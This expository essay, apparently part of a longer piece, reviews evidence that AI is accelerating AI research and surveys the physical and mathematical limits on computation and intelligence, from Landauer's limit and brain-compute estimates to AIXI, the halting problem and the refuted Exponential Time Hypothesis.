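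METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that guess means AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

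Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The redactions matter most for Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its willingness to disclose the redactions is some reason to trust it.

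The finding surprised some specialists. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

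A doubled pace of progress is not yet an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli's condition concerns progress that keeps accelerating when computing power is fixed, but AI companies' computing power is still growing quickly. To test the condition, researchers would need to know how much more efficient AI becomes for each extra unit of research effort. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. They propose tracking other quantities, such as the share of research spending that goes on capital instead of labour.

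Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of its work led by Claude. He found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Different curves fitted to the published percentages give very different forecasts. If the share was 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August, a straight line reaches 51 percent in February 2027, while a logistic curve reaches 92 percent.

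The remaining tasks may also be the hardest to automate. If people always had to do a tenth of the work, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to tenfold. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far one task can substitute for another, the limit would be about 370-fold.

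## Physical and mathematical limits on computation and intelligence

Even if AI took over every research task, physics and mathematics would still limit it. The physical ceiling is far above human hardware. An ordinary computer at the physical limit could do about 700,000 times as many calculations as the human brain probably needs, using the same 20 watts. Mathematical limits apply to people as well as machines, so they don't keep AI below human level. The limits that could matter within decades are more practical, such as the supply of chips and energy and the time that experiments take.

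### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer that erases one bit of information must give off heat of at least

E = kT ln 2

where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature (300 kelvin) the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

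Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* why erasing a bit can generate heat. The basic laws of physics never turn two different states of the world into the same state. So when a computer resets a bit to 0, information about whether it was 0 or 1 must survive somewhere. If that information ends up in the random motion of molecules, their entropy rises by at least k ln 2, which at temperature *T* means at least kT ln 2 of heat.

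Many ordinary operations erase information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. With random inputs, 2 bits of information go in and 0.81 come out, a loss of 1.19 bits. A NOT gate loses no information, because its output determines its input, so in principle it need not give off any heat.

Reversible computing uses this loophole. Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done entirely in steps that lose no information. The program keeps a record of its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear the record. Landauer's limit then applies only to the bits the computer eventually erases. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that ideas from reversible computing already save some energy in real chips.

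Reversible programs can avoid this heat in principle, but they need more memory and more steps, and real circuits approach zero heat only if they run very slowly. Correcting an error also erases information, so a computer must still release at least kT ln 2 of heat for each error it corrects. Cooling the computer doesn't help much on Earth. At 3 kelvin, each erasure needs about a hundredth as much energy as at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use up the energy saved.

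### From today's chips to Landauer's limit

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, does about 4.5 × 10^15 calculations a second with 8-bit numbers and uses about 1,000 watts, or about 4.5 × 10^12 calculations per joule. To compare this with Landauer's limit, we need to know how many bits each calculation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a note from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates about ten bits. Two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out, which loses 8 bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more.

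If each calculation erases ten bits, the limit is 3.5 × 10^19 calculations per joule, about 8 million times the B200's figure.

A reliable chip could not use all of this headroom. A transistor holds its state behind an energy barrier *E*, and heat knocks it over the barrier with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of only kT ln 2, that probability is one half, which makes the stored bit useless. Reducing the probability to one in 10^15 takes a barrier of about 35kT, or 50 times Landauer's minimum. If each switch wastes that much energy, the headroom shrinks to a factor of about 150,000.

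CMOS, the type of circuit used in today's chips, will probably reach its efficiency limit even sooner. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds up the energy that CMOS chips use to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leakage. If switching were the only use of energy, chips could do about 1.9 × 10^16 4-bit calculations per joule. With wires and leakage included, the paper's central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10^15, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips. Wires matter so much because shrinking the transistors barely changes how much charge a centimetre of wire stores per volt.

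That factor of 200 is uncertain, since the estimate for switching alone runs from 3.3 × 10^14 to 1.1 × 10^18. If it is right, it leaves room for 7.6 doublings. Ho and colleagues report that efficiency has doubled every 2.7 years since 2000, and at that rate it would reach this limit by about 2044. Going from the B200 to Landauer's limit at the same rate would take about 62 years. As with the end of Dennard scaling, one kind of circuit would stop improving long before it reached the limit set by physics.

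### How much computing the brain needs

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods of estimating the answer. The method Carlsmith trusts most starts from the brain's mechanisms. Between 10^13 and 10^15 signals pass through synapses (the connections between neurons) each second, and imitating each signal might take 1 to 100 calculations. That gives 10^13 to 10^17 calculations a second.

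Another method uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) puts the brain's power use at about 20 watts, so at body temperature the brain can erase at most 6.7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every calculation that a computer needs to imitate the brain corresponds to at least one erasure in the brain, the computer needs at most that many calculations a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider that argument airtight, but thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher.

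Carlsmith thinks it is more likely than not that 10^15 calculations a second would be enough to do tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 would be needed at under 10 percent.

| | Power (watts) | Calculations per second | Calculations per joule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human brain, Carlsmith's central estimate | 20 | 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,000 | 4.5 × 10^15 | 4.5 × 10^12 |
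| Computer at Landauer's limit | 20 | 7 × 10^20 | 3.5 × 10^19 |

By this estimate the brain is about eleven times as energy-efficient as the B200, and a machine at Landauer's limit would be 700,000 times as efficient as the brain. If the brain needs 10^17 calculations a second, that machine would still be 7,000 times as efficient. If it needs 10^21, no conventional computer could match it on 20 watts. But a computer can be larger than a brain and use more power. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains.

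The comparison covers hardware only. A single B200 already exceeds Carlsmith's central estimate, but its speed is useless without enough memory, fast access to that memory and a suitable program. Training the program also takes far more computation than running it once. For one image classifier in Carlsmith's report, training took about a billion times as much computation as labelling a single picture.

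### How fast matter can compute

Landauer's limit concerns energy that a computer turns into heat. Quantum mechanics also limits how fast a computer can go with the energy it contains. To carry out a step, a system has to change into a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the old one. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy *E* above its lowest possible level needs a time of at least πħ/2E for this, so it can take at most

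2E/πħ

steps a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. One joule therefore allows about 6 × 10^33 steps a second. Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each one runs more slowly in proportion.

Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. He divided the total energy of a mass *m*, mc², by Planck's constant *h* to get a limit of mc²/h bits a second, or 1.36 × 10^50 for a kilogram. Lloyd reports that critics faulted the derivation for misreading the uncertainty principle. The later theorem has a sounder basis, and its limit for the same energy is exactly four times as high.

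Memory has a limit too. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein argued that a region of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most

I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where *c* is the speed of light. A kilogram in a one-litre sphere could hold no more than 1.6 × 10^42 bits. The argument applies to isolated systems whose gravity is weak, and as far as anyone knows only a black hole reaches the bound.

In 2000 Lloyd combined these ideas to describe a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop". If all its mass were available as energy for computing, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 steps a second. Lloyd calculated that its memory would hold about 2 × 10^31 bits, far below Bekenstein's bound.

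Lloyd's laptop is unlikely ever to be built. Its memory would be a plasma at almost 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion, and the estimate assumes complete control over that plasma. Even if the laptop made only one error in 10^10 steps, clearing the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off.

Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more useful. If each atomic nucleus in a kilogram stored one bit, and the bits changed as fast as normal electrical forces allow, the computer could perform about 10^40 steps a second. Even if imitating one of the brain's calculations took 10,000 such steps, the kilogram would match 10^21 brains at Carlsmith's central estimate. Getting data in and out would be a problem, though, because reading 10^23 bits once at 10^12 bits a second would take about 3,000 years.

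### Practical headroom in factors of ten

Engineers will run short of chips, energy and ideas long before they reach the physical limits of Lloyd's laptop. Forethought estimated these nearer limits in terms of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better software. It did not account for regulation, cost or public opposition, and it calls its work a rough note.

The chip estimate comes from the calculations above, which give two factors of ten with current technology and about six at Landauer's limit. For chip production, Forethought assumes that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now uses. Together these give about five factors of ten. Collecting all the Sun's output would add nine more.

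The software estimate, 12 factors of ten, is the least reliable. A brain that does 10^15 calculations a second does about 10^24 in thirty years of learning. Forethought expected training GPT-6 to take 10^29, and treated the difference as room for five factors of ten of improvement. It then added four to ten more, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution had no reason to find the best possible learning method. That gives a range of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

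Both ends of that comparison could be wrong. Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain could add two factors of ten to the first five or subtract two. If training computation had grown 4.1-fold a year since GPT-4, the largest training runs of 2026 would have taken about 1.4 × 10^27 calculations, which would remove nearly two of the five. The estimate of the last four to ten factors is based on judgement rather than measurement.

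The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates that effective compute is growing about tenfold a year. It multiplies yearly gains of 1.5-fold from better chips, 2.5-fold from higher spending and 3-fold from better algorithms, then rounds the result from 11.25 down to 10. If growth stayed at tenfold a year, the room for improvement in software alone would last 12 years. Software and chip technology together would last 18 years, and all three sources would last 23 years on Earth or 32 with the Sun's entire energy output. Counting from Forethought's note of March 2025, those last two periods would end in 2048 and 2057.

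Growth would not stay tenfold until the end, however, because the three sources would run out at different times.

| Source of growth | Headroom (factors of ten) | Growth per year | Years it would last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 12 | 3-fold | 25 |
| Chip technology, current type | 2 | 1.5-fold | 11 |
| Chip technology, up to Landauer's limit | 6 | 1.5-fold | 34 |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | 2.5-fold | 13 |
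| Chip production with all the Sun's energy | 14 | 2.5-fold | 35 |

If production stayed on Earth, it would reach its limit after about 13 years, and growth would drop from about 11-fold to 4.5-fold a year. After 25 years software gains would end too, leaving only the 1.5-fold yearly gain from chips. The two sources are only roughly comparable, since Forethought measures chips by calculations per joule and Genewein and colleagues by calculations per dollar. AI that speeds up its own development could also reach these limits much sooner.

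Reaching the Earth figure would require 3,000 times today's energy, which would mean capturing about a third of all the sunlight that falls on the planet. People would probably object well before that point, and a shortage of electricity is likely to slow growth earlier than the table suggests.

Even so, if effective compute grew tenfold each year, it would increase by a factor of 10 billion in ten years. Genewein and colleagues point out that for every copy of an AI system people can run today, they could then run more copies than there are people on Earth.

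More effective compute doesn't guarantee much more capability. According to the scaling law for pretraining loss, increasing effective compute by a factor of 10^23 would close more than 99.9 percent of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor. A method can therefore reach its own ceiling while physics still allows far more computation.

### AIXI and the upper bound on intelligence

Hutter and Legg approached the question from the other end, by defining the most intelligent agent possible. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent, π, chooses actions, and an environment, μ, responds with observations and rewards. The agent's score is

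Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, in line with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

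Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earned the full reward in the third and nothing elsewhere would score 0.125. A generalist that earned 0.6 in all three would score 0.525. Deep Blue likewise has a very low score because it is good only at chess.

AIXI, which gets the highest possible score, considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far and gives simpler ones more weight. It works out the possible futures under each and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires determining which of the shorter candidates ever finish, and no general method can do that.

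AIXI would not always succeed, because it can only use the information it has. *Universal Intelligence* gives the example of a game in which a player wins $10 each time they answer "yes". After twelve wins, "yes" is the intelligent answer, even if the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says it a thirteenth time.

*Universal Intelligence* does not establish how far below the maximum people score. It suggests that they might not score very high compared with some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The maximum score of 1 results from the choice to cap rewards.

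### Hutter on whether intelligence can explode

In his 2012 paper, Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If a simulated world and everyone in it ran a thousand times faster, the inhabitants would notice only that the world outside seemed to slow down. If only one inhabitant ran faster, that inhabitant could think longer about each observation and would probably make better decisions. But thinking can extract only so much from a limited amount of information. Once agents reached the upper bound on intelligence, they could differ only in speed and in what they had observed.

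Hutter also thought an explosion was implausible on fixed hardware, even with better algorithms. This conflicts with Forethought's estimate that software offers the most room for improvement of any source on Earth. Hutter gives little argument for his claim, and the large gains in algorithmic efficiency since 2012 count against it, though researchers also had increasing computing power for experiments during that time.

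Small differences near the top of a bounded score could still matter. Hutter suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead might decide who survives, much as a split second decides a race. Conversely, Ord warns that METR's time horizon could go to infinity without other measures of intelligence doing the same, and he thinks it is probably the wrong tool for detecting an intelligence explosion.

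### Objections to the measure

The most damaging objection, which comes partly from Hutter himself, concerns how the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs it. This hardly matters for predicting a sequence, because changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such guarantee holds for agents that act.

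Leike and Hutter's proof uses a reference machine that gives very high probability to the belief that any departure from a certain routine leads to zero reward forever. An AIXI built on that machine follows the routine as long as it expects even a small reward from it, so it never discovers that the belief is false. It can score close to the minimum when its intelligence is measured with a different reference machine. Any computable agent can score close to the maximum with a suitable choice of machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is optimal only relative to a chosen machine.

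*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to the weights because environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. An agent could therefore do very badly in nearly all complex environments and lose very little of its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor altogether as a basis for defining intelligence.

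Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, acknowledge further problems. The original theory places AIXI outside the world it models, so it cannot represent itself or another AIXI, although recent work has extended the theory to cover such cases. An average over all computable worlds may also be a poor guide to usefulness in this one. They still consider AIXI the best theoretical account of an upper limit. It shows that the idea of a most intelligent agent makes sense once the tasks and their weights are fixed. But those choices can change which agent ranks first, whereas Hutter's rescaling of chess scores preserves the ranking.

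### Proved limits and conjectured ones

The best-known proved limit on computation concerns programs that never finish. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The argument is short:

1. Suppose such a program exists, and name it H.
2. Write a new program, D, that takes any program as its input and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own code.
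3. Make D do the opposite: if H answers "stops", D runs forever, and if H answers "runs forever", D stops.
4. Give D its own code. If D stops, then it runs forever, and if it runs forever, then it stops. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some true statements unprovable. No increase in intelligence or computing power would make those statements provable from the same axioms. The theorem also limits Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for self-improving AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. It would miss helpful changes that it cannot prove helpful.

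Both theorems are compatible with AI that is much more capable than people. They rule out a method that works in every case, but programmers and programs often settle particular cases. Most scientists think that a computer could in principle simulate the brain, in which case the same limits apply to human reasoning. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees and suggests that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can reproduce.

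Some problems can be solved, but only slowly. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that any algorithm that plays perfect chess on an *n* × *n* board needs time that grows exponentially with *n*. This limit applies to future algorithms too, though the theorem doesn't cover the ordinary board, whose size is fixed.

Many other supposed limits are conjectures. In the problem 3-SAT, a solver must set *n* yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts, which is 2.6 × 10^120 for 400 variables. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that the whole universe could have performed roughly 10^120 steps since it began. If no method were much faster than trying every combination, even a galaxy of perfect computers would fail on fairly small cases.

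In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with *n* in the worst case. Researchers used it for decades to argue that other problems were hard. In October 2026, AI refuted it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which credits an internal Claude model with finding the core algorithm without human input.

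An algorithm can take less than exponential time and still be slow. One that took 2^√*n* steps on a problem with *n* variables would need about a million steps for 400 variables, but 1.3 × 10^30 for 10,000. The larger question, known as P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can check quickly, where "quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. This question is still open, and an algorithm that took 2^√*n* steps wouldn't settle it, because 2^√*n* eventually outgrows any fixed power.

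Treating the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a ceiling on AI would have been a mistake, and AI found the error. Most experts think that P and NP differ, but a proof of this would leave AI a lot of room to improve. Such results usually concern the hardest cases, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate methods often do well in practice. Delivery companies, for example, plan good routes every day without finding the best possible ones. People face the same hard cases, and their brains run much more slowly than computer hardware.

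### Limits that more thinking does not remove

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would constrain even a superintelligent system: physics, real time, manipulating matter, ignorance, the complexity of problems and logic. Real time and manipulating matter may be the most important in practice. Nobody can simulate an organism, an economy or (because of chaos) next month's weather precisely enough to replace observation, so researchers have to wait for events to happen. Factories and instruments also take time to build.

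Suppose a research programme takes ten years, of which people spend six thinking and four waiting for experiments. AI that thought infinitely fast would still need four years for the experiments, so it would finish only 2.5 times as fast. To an AI system thinking a thousand times as fast as a person, a one-day experiment would seem to last almost three years, and like Hutter's sped-up agent, it would have little new to think about in that time.

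Better thinking can reduce the time spent waiting for experimental results. A good scientist chooses experiments that rule out more possibilities, runs them in parallel and uses simulation where it is accurate enough. How much time this would save depends on the field. Software research needs little beyond computers, while a trial that has to follow patients for five years will take at least that long, however well it is designed.

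Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, has proposed a more speculative limit called the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed. According to the report, a model trained only on science from before Newton probably could not have reasoned its way to general relativity. If AI needs new concepts to go much further, it may have to form them from raw data and test them against the world, which would limit its progress to the speed of experiments. AI's recent mathematical discoveries are some evidence that it can go beyond what it was taught, but mathematicians can check a proof without experiments. The report adds that large groups of AI systems might far surpass people even if this barrier held back each system.

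Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI may become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are. It quotes Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that automated research would quickly make AI far better than human experts, but is less sure that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main obstacle to such technologies.

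Epoch AI proposes that researchers choose one technology, state exactly how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and then estimate the time and materials needed. One precedent is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel and that gunpowder rockets could not, made 41 years before any rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples and that the failures might look much worse. Damon Binder has made one estimate of the kind it proposes, for a solar power system that robots could build, and found that the system could double in size within weeks, so physical work need not always be slow.

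Delays of this kind slow AI down but don't keep people ahead of it. Human scientists wait just as long for a five-year trial, and an AI system that was better at choosing which drug to test would still get more out of each trial.
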